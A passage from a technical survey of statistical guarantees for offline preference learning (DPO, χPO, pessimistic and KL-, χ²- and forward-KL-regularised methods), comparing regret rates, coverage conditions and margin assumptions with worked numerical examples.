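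Tuning β can't give DPO the same guarantee. In Huang and colleagues' example with responses P, Q, R and S, some logs contain neither Q nor R, and the learner may pick the reward function that wrongly gives R the top reward. If β = 1/(2 log n), DPO splits its probability almost equally between P and R, so its regret relative to always choosing P is about 0.25. A smaller β increases the regret.

A larger β would fix this one prompt, so the full proof adds a second prompt where P is only slightly better than the alternatives and a large β leaves too much probability on the worse responses. For any β, the regret is at least of order 1/log n with constant probability, while χPO's regret is of order 1/√n. Halving a regret that shrinks like 1/log n requires increasing the number of comparisons from n to n².

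### DPO and responses outside the log

DPO has a further weakness that standard RLHF avoids. Its loss depends only on the probabilities the policy gives to logged responses. Suppose the log contains A and B but never C. Moving 99% of the probability of both A and B to C leaves the DPO loss unchanged, because the ratio between their probabilities stays the same. If C is worthless, the policy loses almost all of its reward.

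*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can put probability on responses the reference policy never produces, even when its implicit reward is nearly correct, including its level. In the paper's counterexample, the reference policy produces only two of three responses, and the DPO policy's implicit reward for each of those two is slightly too low, by an amount e. Their probabilities then add up to exp(−e/β), and the rest goes to the third response. With e = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third response gets 9.5%.

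Song and colleagues include the KL penalty in the policy's value. The learned policy gives some probability to the third response, which the reference policy never produces, so the penalty is infinite and the value is −∞. Without the penalty, the loss in reward is at most 9.5% of the reward range and approaches zero as e does. The counterexample therefore shows that DPO can fail to keep the penalty finite, but the loss in reward is large only if the level of the implicit reward is also unconstrained, as in the example with 99%.

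Global coverage means that the density ratio between any policy and the reference policy is at most a constant C_glo. Local coverage limits the ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. Under global coverage, DPO's regularised regret is at most of order C_glo √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the log. Standard RLHF needs only local coverage, provided the learned reward stays between −R′ and R′. Its policy then has a KL divergence from the reference policy of at most 2R′/β, where β is the weight on the KL penalty, because beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward.

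The difference comes from which responses each method uses to measure the penalty. Standard RLHF uses new responses from the current policy, so the penalty rises when that policy produces something the reference policy would not. These responses need no human labels. Song and colleagues use the same idea in hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it from new, unlabelled responses.

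Local coverage can still be poor, because a small KL divergence allows very large density ratios. Song and colleagues conjecture that this prevents standard RLHF from achieving a useful guarantee from single-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues' 1/log n lower bound supports this conjecture, because DPO and exact KL-penalised RLHF return the same policy in their example.

Labelling the new responses helps much more. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* studies a version of DPO that samples a new batch of responses from the current policy in each round and labels them. Once the batches exceed a size that depends on coverage, the distance to the target policy shrinks by a constant factor per round. Reaching a distance ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε), whereas any learner limited to the original log needs a number proportional to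 1/ε² in the worst case.

Moving probability away from logged responses is sometimes correct. DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response during training. In Huang and colleagues' example this is harmful, because the probability goes to R. Song and colleagues point out that it can be correct when responses share features. If rewards rise steadily with one feature and the log contains only responses with low and medium values of it, a good learner should shift probability from both to an unlogged response with a high value.

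### Does adding a supervised loss solve the problem?

A popular fix adds a second loss to DPO, the average of −log π(y | x) over a baseline set of responses, usually the preferred ones. In the case where DPO could move 99% of the probability to C, doing so would raise this term by log 100 ≈ 4.6, which rules that solution out.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, argue that the supervised loss is a form of pessimism. They start from a maximin problem, in which the learner picks the policy with the best worst case over reward functions:

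max over π, min over r of { η[J_r(π) − J_r(π_base) − β KL(π‖π_ref)] + L(r) }.

L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss, η sets the strength of the pessimism, π_base is the baseline policy and π_ref is the reference policy. If the maximum and minimum can be swapped, the best policy for a given r, which solves the inner problem, has the closed form above. Substituting it leaves the DPO loss plus ηβ times the average of −log π(y | x) under the baseline. They add that β in DPO changes only the size of each comparison's gradient, while the supervised loss changes its direction.

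For the maximin problem, they prove that regret is at most of order (C_r² + 1)/√n + KL(π⋆‖π_ref)/√n, ignoring factors for reward range and class size, where C_r is the coverage coefficient for the reward class. This guarantee holds for general classes, including neural networks, but the swap requires a convexity-like condition. Linear rewards meet this condition because the average of two linear rewards is also linear. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a similar method and leaves automatic selection of the strength of pessimism to future work.

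Huang and colleagues object that neural networks don't satisfy the condition, and prove that the method can fail without it. In their example, the reward class contains only the two functions that disagree about Q and R. When the log contains neither response, both functions fit it equally well. The supervised loss is also the same for both, because Q and R are equally likely under the reference policy, so the method may return the policy that favours R. The lower bound of order 1/log n holds however heavily the supervised loss is weighted.

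Adding the average of the two functions to the class would solve this problem. The average gives Q and R a reward of 0.5 each, the same as P, and the swapped objective selects it because it leaves less to gain from choosing Q or R. The resulting policy almost always chooses P.

The two results are consistent, since one concerns the maximin problem and the other the loss that developers minimize in practice. The disagreement is over the condition, which Liu, Lu and colleagues say is mild and Huang and colleagues say is unrealistic. A class of two functions is an extreme case, and a large network may be able to represent something close to the average. But nobody has shown that coming close is enough, so for neural networks the supervised loss is a sensible heuristic without a single-policy guarantee.

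### When another model produced the log

Logged preferences, especially in public datasets, often come from a model other than the reference policy. In that case, penalizing the new policy for moving away from the reference policy gives little assurance that the log covers the new policy's responses.

Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two resulting types of reward hacking. In Type I, the failure already described for greedy methods, the learner adopts a poor response that looks good by chance. In Type II, the learner abandons a good response that the initial model already favoured, because the response has few comparisons and looks bad by chance.

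Their Type I example has three responses, a uniform initial policy and a log in which the best response is common. One unlucky comparison involving a poor response is enough to mislead DPO at any β and χPO at any β up to 1/3. The regret exceeds 0.15 with probability at least 0.099, however long the log is. This is consistent with Theorem 3.1 because the log does not come from the reference policy. In the Type II example, the initial policy is already the best in its class. DPO, with or without the supervised loss, and χPO with β up to 1 each make it worse by more than 0.1 with probability at least 0.099.

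Their remedy for Type I, POWER, solves a maximin problem like that of Liu, Lu and colleagues but replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy, which rewards spreading probability over many responses. The regret bound therefore doesn't grow when the best policy is far from the initial one. POWER finds the best policy in the Type I example but still fails in the Type II example. For Type II, the researchers gradually change the training labels so that rarely compared pairs stop affecting the policy. This leaves the initial model's preferences about those pairs almost unchanged, which helps only if those preferences were good.

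Their experiments fit the concern about mismatched logs. They measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following. With existing data from other models, χPO scored 11.1% and 13.2% in two settings, while DPO scored 18.5% and 22.5%. When the initial model generated the responses, χPO scored 42.1% and 44.3%, while DPO scored 40.9% and 44.2%. The initial models also differed between these conditions, so the mismatch may not explain the whole change.

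More recent variants relax other assumptions. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts χPO to protect annotators' privacy and tolerate corrupted labels. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, which splits the log into equal parts and trains a DPO-like policy on each. PEPO gives each response a probability based on the lowest that any of these policies assigns to it, after an adjustment for each prompt. A response that one policy overrates by chance therefore gains little.

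PEPO's guarantee depends on single-policy coverage and doesn't require knowing the logging policy or C(π⋆), though it bounds regularised regret. It also treats every response separately, and the bound on the required number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of possible responses. For one prompt with 10⁴⁷ possible responses and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires 774 policies, but in the experiments two or three were enough to stop win rates from falling during training. Barla and colleagues leave open whether a DPO-like method can have such a guarantee for general policy classes when the logging policy is unknown. POWER's theorem comes close to this, but its maximin problem matches the training loss only under regularity conditions on the reward class.

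## How fast does regret fall when the penalty is part of the objective?

So far the KL penalty has shaped what the learner does without affecting how we measure the result. Suppose now that the measure includes it, so that a policy's regularised value is

J_β(π) = J(π) − β KL(π‖μ),

where μ is the logging policy, which also serves as the reference policy, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The best policy under this measure, π⋆_β, is the closed-form KL-penalised policy for the true reward. It usually spreads its probability over several responses. Regularised regret relative to this policy can shrink like 1/n, whereas the worst-case bounds on unregularised regret shrink like 1/√n.

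### Why small reward errors cost so little

The closed form gives r⋆ = β log(π⋆_β/μ) + β log Z. Substituting this into J_β leaves a constant minus β KL(π‖π⋆_β), so for any policy π,

regularised regret = β KL(π‖π⋆_β).

A greedy learner uses the same closed form with the fitted reward r̂ and obtains a policy π̂. Write e = r̂ − r⋆ for the reward error. Comparing the two closed forms gives

β KL(π̂‖π⋆_β) = E_π̂[e] + β log E_π̂[exp(−e/β)].

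When e is small, the second term is approximately −E_π̂[e] + Var_π̂(e)/(2β). The parts that are linear in e cancel, and only the variance remains. Taylor's theorem makes this exact:

regularised regret = Var_π̃(e)/(2β).

Here π̃ is the closed-form policy for some reward between r̂ and r⋆. The variance is computed within each prompt, then averaged over prompts. Adding the same constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the variance, so the formula suits comparison data.

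The cancellation happens because the penalised objective is curved and therefore flat at its peak, so a small change in the policy there barely lowers it. The unpenalised objective is linear in the probabilities, so its best policy puts all the probability on one response, and a small reward error can move the learned policy to a different one.

In the example with responses A, B and C, the best penalised policy at β = 0.5 assigns them probabilities of 35%, 61% and 4%. If the fitted reward of C is 0.2 too high, the regularised regret is 0.0021. Halving the error to 0.1 reduces the regret to 0.00046, a slightly larger reduction than the factor of four that a quadratic would give.

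To turn this into a rate, suppose π̃ makes no response more than K times as likely as the logging policy does. Its variance is then at most K times the variance under μ, which is half the mean squared error (MSE) on logged pairs. Therefore

regularised regret ≤ K × MSE/(4β).

With maximum likelihood, the MSE shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, and so does the regret. The unregularised bounds shrink only like 1/√n because they contain the square root of the MSE.

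### From covering every policy to covering one

K is the difficult term because π̃ depends on the fitted reward and so isn't known in advance. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024), which gave the first 1/n rate for this offline problem, handled this by requiring the log to cover every policy. Its sample bound is of order D² log N/(βε), where ε is the permitted regularised regret, N is the covering number and D² is the largest value of the coverage measure over all prompts and responses.

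Zhao and colleagues replaced that maximum with an average under π⋆_β. Their algorithm subtracts an uncertainty allowance from each fitted reward so that, with high probability, the lowered reward is at most the true reward plus an offset that depends only on the prompt. It then applies the closed form to the lowered rewards.

The usual proof for pessimistic methods isn't sharp enough here. It bounds the regret by the average amount by which the learner underestimates rewards under the best policy. The KL terms cancel along the way, so the bound is linear in the error and gives 1/√n. Zhao and colleagues keep the quadratic form and use pessimism to remove π̃. Once the offset is gone, e is never positive. Consider the policies on the path from π⋆_β to π̂. Each step along the path moves probability away from the most underestimated responses, which are also the ones with the largest e². The average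 of e² therefore falls along the path, and its value under π⋆_β is an upper limit for all the policies in between. Up to constants and logarithms, this gives

regularised regret ≤ D²(π⋆_β) log N/(βn).

The improvement is large when the log contains rare, useless responses. In the three-response example, adding the useless response D raises the maximum D² from 100 to 10,000. With numerical rewards and β = 0.5, adding D raises the average D² only from 6.4 to 7.0.

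The same rate holds for comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. The theorem for comparisons uses the smaller of D² and the worst-case density ratio of π⋆_β, but the published proof derives only the D² version.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. Let C be an upper limit on the density ratio of π⋆_β. For small ε, every method needs at least order C log N/(βε) samples on some problem. In the hard problem, each of S prompts has a common response and a rare one that the logging policy gives with probability 1/C. The reward gap is set so that the best penalised policy gives each response about half the probability. Only about n/(SC) samples per prompt involve the rare response, so the learner can't detect a change of size √(SC/n) in its reward. Guessing the direction of that change wrongly adds regret proportional to the square of the change divided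 by β, which is of order SC/(βn).

This C is measured for the penalised optimum, not for a policy that always picks the best response. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the largest density ratio is 4.3 for the penalised optimum and 100 for always choosing response C. Part of the improvement over the earlier bounds therefore comes from using a target policy that is easier to cover.

### Two regimes for a finite set of responses

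The upper bound contains D² and the lower bound contains C, which can differ greatly. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap up to logarithmic factors for S prompts with A responses each, where every response has its own reward. The data are noisy numerical rewards instead of comparisons. The algorithm averages the observed rewards of each response and subtracts an allowance inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times that response was observed. The general method's allowance must be valid for the whole reward class, which makes it larger than necessary here and adds a factor of SA to the bound.

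Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regularised regret is the smaller of

SAC/(βn) and √(SAC/n).

The first expression comes from the quadratic argument and the second from the ordinary linear one. They are equal when β = √(SAC/n). With ten prompts, ten responses and C = 3, SAC is 300, so for n = 30,000 the two are equal at β = 0.1. The table uses SAC = 300 throughout.

| β | Regret at n = 30,000 | Regret at n = 3,000,000 |
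|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A hundred times as much data reduces the regret a hundredfold in the first row but only tenfold in the last, because the penalty there is too weak for its curvature to matter until n reaches about three million. A fixed β eventually gives the 1/n rate, but a β that shrinks like 1/√n never does. The earlier general bound has an extra factor of SA = 100, so in the first cell it would give a useless value of 2 instead of 0.02.

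Ji and colleagues prove matching lower bounds in both regimes when β is at most about 1/(4 log C). For C = 3 that limit is 0.23, so the figures for β = 0.5 are only upper bounds.

The factor A arises for different reasons under strong and weak penalties. Under a strong penalty, the best policy gives every response a particular probability, so the learner must estimate all the rewards well, and mistakes on different responses add up. Under a weak penalty, the rate has a factor A that the unpenalised rate, √(SC/n), lacks, because C means something different in the two problems when several responses tie for best. Suppose the logging policy chooses uniformly among 30 responses, of which ten are equally good and the rest are worse. As β approaches zero, the penalised optimum spreads evenly over the ten, so its density ratio is 3. A policy that always gives the same one of the ten has a ratio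 of 30. The extra A therefore compensates for a smaller C and doesn't show that a weak penalty makes learning harder.

To prove the lower bound, Ji and colleagues had to study the unpenalised problem with ties. When logging is uniform and K of the A responses are inferior, the best achievable regret is of order K/√(An), up to logarithmic factors. Choosing the response with the highest average reward achieves this rate. With 100 responses, the regret is about ten times smaller when 10 are inferior than when 99 are. Uniform logging makes all the reward estimates equally accurate, so pessimism isn't needed.

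### What a greedy method pays

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a greedy method can also reach the 1/n rate, which matters because pessimism is hard to compute with a neural reward model. When its policy class matches the reward class, exact DPO returns the greedy policy, so the guarantee applies to it too.

The proof uses the fact that the closed form limits density ratios to at most exp(1/β). This limit also applies to π̃, so K is at most exp(1/β) and the bound K × MSE/(4β) follows without a separate assumption about π̃. The log only has to cover the reference policy, which it does if that policy produced it.

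Wu and colleagues describe this as single-policy coverage, while a later paper on forward-KL penalties says their result needs all-policy coverage. Both descriptions have some basis, because the theorem assumes coverage of one policy and the penalty then guarantees coverage of all the candidates, with a constant that can be very large. The next table shows the number of comparisons needed for a regularised regret of 0.01, with a million candidate reward functions and δ = 0.01. The published theorem contains exp(2/β) because the proof applies the density-ratio limit to both responses in a pair. The second response comes from the reference policy, so one factor of exp(1/β) is enough.

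| β | exp(1/β) | Comparisons, published bound | Comparisons, with one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 222,000 | 82,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 3.3 million | 444,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 146 trillion | 6.6 billion |

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. A small example shows that greedy methods can't avoid it entirely. Suppose a prompt has two worthless responses, and the logging policy gives the second with probability exp(−1/β), or about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.1. There is a 91% chance that this response never appears in a log of 1,000 comparisons. If the reward class also contains a function that gives it a reward of 1, that function fits such a log as well as the true reward does, and the greedy learner may pick it. The learner's policy then gives the second response half of the probability, with a regularised regret of 0.43. This happens even though the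 best penalised policy is the logging policy itself, so coverage of the best policy is perfect. A greedy method therefore needs a log of order exp(1/β) to reliably avoid this error, although the example doesn't show that the factor must also multiply 1/ε.

The 1/n rate is consistent with Huang and colleagues' lower bound of order 1/log n for DPO. Their example of DPO's failure, with responses P, Q, R and S, sets β = 1/(2 log n), so exp(1/β) is n². The greedy guarantee gives no useful bound for such a β.

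Wu and colleagues ran online learning experiments with six possible responses and five-dimensional features. Under the Bradley–Terry model, regret grew similarly for greedy sampling and two versions of an optimistic method, though greedy sampling did slightly worse as rounds accumulated. The comparison used β = 1, and further greedy runs used β = 1/2 and 1/3. Over that range exp(1/β) is at most about 20, so the experiments did not test penalties small enough to make the exponential factor very large.

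### Stronger and weaker penalties than KL

A different penalty, of the form β E_μ[f(π/μ)], can remove the coverage factor if f is α-strongly convex, meaning that its second derivative is at least some α > 0 everywhere. The χ² penalty meets this condition with α = 1. The KL penalty doesn't, because its f is x log x, whose second derivative, 1/x, approaches zero as the density ratio x grows.

Let π⋆ be the best policy under this penalty and π̂ the greedy one, and write w = (π⋆ − π̂)/μ. Since π̂ maximises the objective with the fitted reward, the curvature of the penalty makes π⋆ worse than π̂ on that objective by at least (αβ/2) E_μ[w²]. Switching to the true reward changes the difference by −E_μ[we]. Hence

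regularised regret ≤ E_μ[−we − (αβ/2)w²] ≤ MSE/(4αβ).

The last step picks the worst possible w and uses the fact that w averages to zero for each prompt. The result is the KL bound with K replaced by 1/α, and the only policy in it is the logging policy. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar bound in a different way, for both numerical rewards and comparisons. They show that on the order of log N/(αβε) samples are enough, without pessimism or a coverage condition, and prove a matching lower bound.

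With a million comparisons, the MSE is at most about 0.00095, by the earlier calculation. At β = 0.1, the χ² bound is then 0.0024, while the greedy KL bound is 52.

Their simulations, which used numerical rewards, agree with this contrast. In two-response problems taken from the lower-bound proofs, regret fell roughly as 1/n under both penalties (the fitted log-log slope was close to −1). In a problem with 100 responses and 20 features, they compared uniform logging with two policies that mostly chose low-reward responses. The differences in regret between logging policies persisted as n grew under the KL penalty, but nearly disappeared under χ² once n was large.

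They also used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, treating each image as a prompt and the ten digits as responses. One logging policy was uniform, and the other gave half of its probability to the digit 0. Under KL, the choice of logging policy mattered for smaller samples, but the difference faded as n grew, and it faded sooner under χ². The simulations support the 1/n rate, but the problems are small, and the two-response ones were designed to show that rate.

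The penalty can also run in the opposite direction. The forward KL divergence, KL(μ‖π), punishes a policy for making the logging policy's responses too rare. Up to a constant, it is the supervised loss discussed earlier, averaged over all the logging policy's responses instead of only the preferred ones. Its best policy is

π⋆(y | x) = β μ(y | x)/(λ(x) − r⋆(x, y)),

where λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Its f, −log x, isn't strongly convex either. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, give the first 1/n bounds for it, again with pessimism and numerical rewards. The earlier bound had shrunk like 1/√n.

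The argument for ordinary KL breaks down because the error need not fall along the path from π⋆ to π̂. Their replacement bounds the regularised regret by

(2/β) E_π⋆[(π⋆/μ)(r⋆ − r̂)²].

The extra density ratio comes from the closed form's sensitivity to reward errors. With λ fixed, raising a response's reward changes its probability at a rate of π²/(βμ), so the effect is especially large for responses that are far more likely under the policy than under μ. For finite problems, the number of samples needed is of order C²SA/(βε). The lower bound is of order SA/(βε) and uses uniform logging, so it establishes the 1/n rate but doesn't settle the right dependence on C. When the penalty is weak, the same method still has a guarantee of order 1/√n that doesn't depend on β.

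The three-response example shows what each penalty allows. The table gives the best policy at β = 0.5 when the true rewards are known.

| Penalty | Share of C | Density ratio of C | True value | Coverage factor in the general upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | 2.6% | 2.6 | 0.34 | none |
| KL | 4.3% | 4.3 | 0.35 | D² |
| Forward KL | 33% | 33 | 0.52 | C × D² |

The same β can give a different penalty strength in each row. Still, the χ² penalty needs no coverage condition largely because the best policy under it stays close to the logging policy, not because the penalty makes C's reward easier to estimate.

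### What small regularised regret implies about true reward

A learner with zero regularised regret can still do much worse than the best response. In the example with the KL penalty at β = 0.5, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a true value of 0.35, so its regret relative to always choosing C is 0.65, however much data the learner has.

Regularised regret can rise while true reward improves. When the fitted reward of C is too high by 0.2, the learned policy gives C a probability of 6.2% instead of 4.3%, and the policy's true reward rises from 0.348 to 0.362. Regularised regret still rises because the policy has moved too far from the reference. Treating that move as an error makes sense if closeness to the reference is valuable in itself, for instance because the reference writes well in ways the reward doesn't capture, but not if the penalty is only a guard against bad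 estimates.

A guarantee about true reward does follow, with an extra term. Since π⋆_β has the highest regularised value, any comparison policy π satisfies

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ regularised regret + β KL(π‖μ).

The second term is a bias that doesn't depend on n, so β must shrink as n grows to make the whole bound small. But the fast-rate term is proportional to 1/(βn), so a smaller β makes it larger. The best tradeoff is to set β proportional to 1/√n, which makes both terms shrink like 1/√n. The 1/n rate therefore doesn't contradict the worst-case lower bounds for true reward.

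The guarantee for true reward is weaker than the one for regularised value, even when π̂ is compared with π⋆_β. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions in terms of their KL divergence, the true values of π̂ and π⋆_β differ by at most √(R/(2β)), where R is the regularised regret. A regularised regret of 0.02 at β = 0.5 allows a difference of about 0.14.

Reducing β especially weakens the greedy guarantee. In the three-response example, β must fall to about 0.066 before the best penalised policy comes within 0.01 of always choosing C, and exp(1/β) is then about 3.8 million.

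## When does the chance of choosing the wrong response fall exponentially?

In the worst case, regret in true reward shrinks no faster than 1/√n. It can shrink much faster when the best response's true reward exceeds every other response's by a fixed amount, because the learner then only has to rank the responses correctly.

Suppose annotators compare two responses whose true rewards differ by 0.5, so the better one wins with probability 0.62. The learner takes a majority vote over m comparisons. It can choose the worse response only if the better one wins at most half of them, which is about 0.12 below its expected share. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−0.03m), which is about 0.05 at m = 100 and about 3 in 10 million at m = 500. Over the same range, the standard error of the estimated win rate drops only from 0.048 to 0.022. Expected regret is 0.5 times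 the probability of a wrong choice, so it also falls exponentially.

### From two responses to a class of reward models

Kang extends this argument to fitted reward models in an April 2026 paper, later revised. The log comes from the reference policy, and the learner greedily chooses the response that the fitted model ranks highest. Kang uses the term "temperature-zero regret" for regret that counts only the true reward of that response.

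Besides realisability, the theorem has two main conditions. The first is that the reward class must be compact when distances between reward functions are measured over all responses the logging policy can produce. This implies a finite covering number at every precision. The second is a uniform margin, which means that under every reward function in the class, and at almost every prompt, a single best response must have a reward at least Δ higher than any other.

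If two reward functions differ by less than Δ/2 on every response, they have the same best responses, because the difference reduces any lead by less than the margin Δ. A finite net of reward functions therefore represents every rule for choosing responses that the class contains. Any two different rules disagree on a positive share of prompts. Let s be the smallest such share. Regret is then either zero or at least sΔ, because a wrong rule loses at least Δ in reward on at least a share s of prompts.

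A function that chooses wrongly also has a higher expected logistic loss than the true reward. For any function, the excess loss is the average KL divergence between its label distribution and the true reward's. This excess is zero only if the function and the true reward differ by a constant for each prompt, on every response the logging policy can produce. By compactness, the excess has a positive minimum, g, over all functions that choose wrongly.

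The fit can therefore go wrong only if the log misstates some function's expected loss by at least g/2. If rewards lie between −B and B after subtracting each prompt's average, the loss on one comparison is at most L = log 2 + 2B. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over a net of N functions with radius g/32 then give

P(the fitted model has positive regret) ≤ 2N exp(−cn), with c = g²/(128L²).

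If Δ_max is the largest possible regret, the expected regret is at most 2Δ_max N exp(−cn). An expected regret of ε therefore takes at most

n = (1/c) log(2Δ_max N/ε)

comparisons, rounded up. Reducing ε tenfold adds 2.3/c comparisons to this number, whereas under a 1/√n rate it multiplies the number by 100.

The result applies to a learner that can find and use the top-ranked response. A policy that samples its responses can still have regret after the fitted model ranks them correctly. In the example with responses A, B and C, the KL-penalised policy at β = 0.1 has a regret of 0.11 even when the fitted rewards are perfect.

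### How coverage enters the exponent

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) is a follow-up in which users have different rewards. It describes the offline result as needing no additional coverage assumption because the reference policy produced the log. But coverage still affects the result through g.

In the three-response example, the logging policy produces the best response, C, 1% of the time. A log of n comparisons contains 2n draws, so the chance that C never appears is 0.99²ⁿ, which is about 0.13 at n = 100 and 0.00004 at n = 500. By the earlier argument about a log without C, the worst-case expected regret is at least 0.25 × 0.99²ⁿ. No method can therefore make the regret fall faster than exponentially, and the exponent is at most about 0.02 per comparison. If the logging policy produced C with probability one in a million, the exponent would be at most about 0.000002, and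 reducing the chance of missing C to 1% would take 2.3 million comparisons.

Compactness guarantees that c is positive but doesn't determine its size. Suppose the class contains only the true rewards and the function that gives C a reward of 0, both of which have a margin of 0.5. The loss gap g is then about 0.0023 and c is about 8 in a billion, so the theorem requires about 760 million comparisons to bring expected regret down to 0.01. The likelihood argument used earlier for finite classes shows that fewer than 7,000 are enough, because the wrong function fits the log at least as well as the true one with probability at most exp(−0.00059n).

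The difference arises because the theorem controls the error in each function's loss separately, while the likelihood argument evaluates the two functions on the same comparisons. The loss gap is roughly proportional to how often C appears, and c contains the square of that gap. Making C ten times rarer therefore multiplies the theorem's requirement by about 100, but the likelihood argument's by only ten.

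This dependence on coverage is also why more data doesn't help the greedy method in Zhu and colleagues' four-response problem. As the log grows, the deciding pair makes up a smaller share of it, so the loss gap shrinks.

### Which rewards need a margin?

If every function in the class must have a margin, nearby functions have the same best responses to almost every prompt. If the class is also connected, all its functions do, so the learner would know those responses before seeing any data. For example, suppose the reward is a weight times the response's length. A positive weight favours the longest response and a negative weight favours the shortest. Moving continuously from one to the other means passing through zero, where all responses tie and the margin disappears.

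Linear rewards with weights in a ball form a connected class, as do neural networks whose weights can take any value in a box. When there is something to learn, such a class can satisfy the condition only if we remove the functions with near-ties, which splits the class into separate pieces.

We can avoid this if only the true reward needs a margin. Take a single prompt, and let C_max be the largest coverage coefficient of any policy that always gives one response. Choosing a wrong response requires an error of at least Δ in a reward difference. By the earlier coverage inequality, the mean squared error on logged pairs must then be at least Δ²/(2(C_max − 1)). Combining this with the likelihood bound for infinite classes gives

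P(wrong response) ≤ e N_b(1/n) exp(−nΔ² / (4π²κ(C_max − 1))),

where N_b is the bracketing number and κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the logistic function. For linear rewards, N_b(1/n) grows only like a power of n, so the exponential eventually dominates. With several prompts, the whole error may fall on one of them, so the exponent is also multiplied by the share of the rarest prompt, unless shared features allow a better bound.

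Kang's offline simulation is closer to this version than to the theorem. It uses 20,000 prompts, each with five features, and six responses logged equally often. The reward is a sum of products of prompt and response features, with 25 unknown weights between 0 and 1. Kang generated random problems until one had a gap of at least 0.2 between the best and second-best responses at every prompt. The 47th qualified, with a smallest gap of 0.27 and an average gap of 1.9. Kang acknowledges that the fitted class does not satisfy the uniform margin condition, because it includes the function with all weights equal to zero.

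Between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted to the average regret across 200 simulated logs falls from about 0.0001 to 0.0000015, a factor of 76. A curve proportional to 1/n falls by only a factor of ten over the same range. On a logarithmic scale, the exponential explained 87.5% of the variation and the 1/n curve explained 65.6%. This comparison somewhat favours the exponential, which has two adjustable numbers while the 1/n curve has one, so it would have been fairer to compare the exponential with a power of n with a free exponent. The simulated problem is also easy, with uniform logging and large gaps, so the results don't show how many comparisons a language model would need.

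The follow-up reports a similar pattern for 10, 50 and 100 simulated users, with 100 prompts and 100 candidate responses for each user.

### Is a fixed margin plausible for language models?

Kang defends the margin by pointing out that users may not reliably notice very small differences in quality, and that a language model's responses are discrete strings rather than points on a continuum. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators also choose almost at random when the reward gap is tiny. Kang's follow-up adds that annotators often disagree in real preference data, and calls it natural to treat responses as equivalent when people can't perceive the difference between them.

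These points don't show that a margin exists. A language model gives some probability to almost any string, including versions of the best response that differ by only a comma or a synonym, and the best response probably isn't better than all of them by a fixed amount. Disagreement among annotators also suggests that many gaps between responses are small. If users can't notice a difference, choosing the slightly worse response does little harm, but the learner still can't identify the best one quickly.

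Treating similar responses as equivalent works better when answers fall into clear groups, such as right and wrong solutions to an arithmetic problem. It works less well for essays, because their quality varies gradually and responses on either side of any boundary between groups will be nearly tied. A margin is also more plausible when the reward model ranks only a few candidate answers.

The defence does support a weaker result, which tolerates a loss of up to ε in reward and needs no margin. With adequate coverage, the chance of losing more than a fixed ε falls exponentially with n, at a rate proportional to ε². This follows from the earlier high-probability bounds, in which n grows like log(1/δ)/ε².

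### Why this does not contradict the 1/√n lower bounds

When two responses are compared n times, expected regret is at most the gap between them times Hoeffding's bound on the chance of choosing the wrong one. The table shows this bound on regret for three gaps.

| Reward gap | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 0.1 | 0.088 | 0.029 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
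| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.012 |

The values in every row eventually fall exponentially, but the row with the largest value changes as n grows. For small gaps, the bound is approximately Δ exp(−nΔ²/8), which is largest at Δ = 2/√n, where it equals about 1.2/√n. A wrong choice does less harm when the gap is smaller, while a larger gap is easier to detect.

Lower bounds of order 1/√n use this freedom to choose the gap after fixing n. In the proof by Zhan and colleagues, one response has a reward of 1/2 and a rarer one has a reward of either 1/2 + x or 1/2 − x. When the coverage limit C is at least 2, every method has an expected regret of at least

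(x/4) exp(−2√e · nx²/C)

in one of the two cases. They then set x in proportion to √(C/n). With C = 100, x is 0.055 for 10,000 comparisons and 0.0055 for a million. If x stayed fixed, the same lower bound would itself fall exponentially.

The offline lower bound in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also relies on target policies that are nearly uniform, so the differences in reward between responses are small relative to the penalty weight. The bound applies to the error in recovering the whole policy, which is harder than finding the top response.

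### When small gaps are rare but possible

A soft margin allows some prompts to have small gaps, provided there are few of them. Zhan and colleagues assume that for every response y and every α > 0,

P(0 < r⋆(x, best response) − r⋆(x, y) < α) ≤ (α/α₀)^k.

If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then k = 1 and α₀ = 1, so at most 10% of prompts have a gap below 0.1. A larger k makes small gaps rarer, and an infinite k rules out gaps below α₀. Exact ties are harmless because either choice is correct.

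Their theorem concerns comparisons of single actions in tasks with several steps. With one step and M possible responses, the greedy method's regret is at most of order

M × [κ² C_act log(N_b(1/n)/δ) / (α₀² n)]^(k/(k+2))

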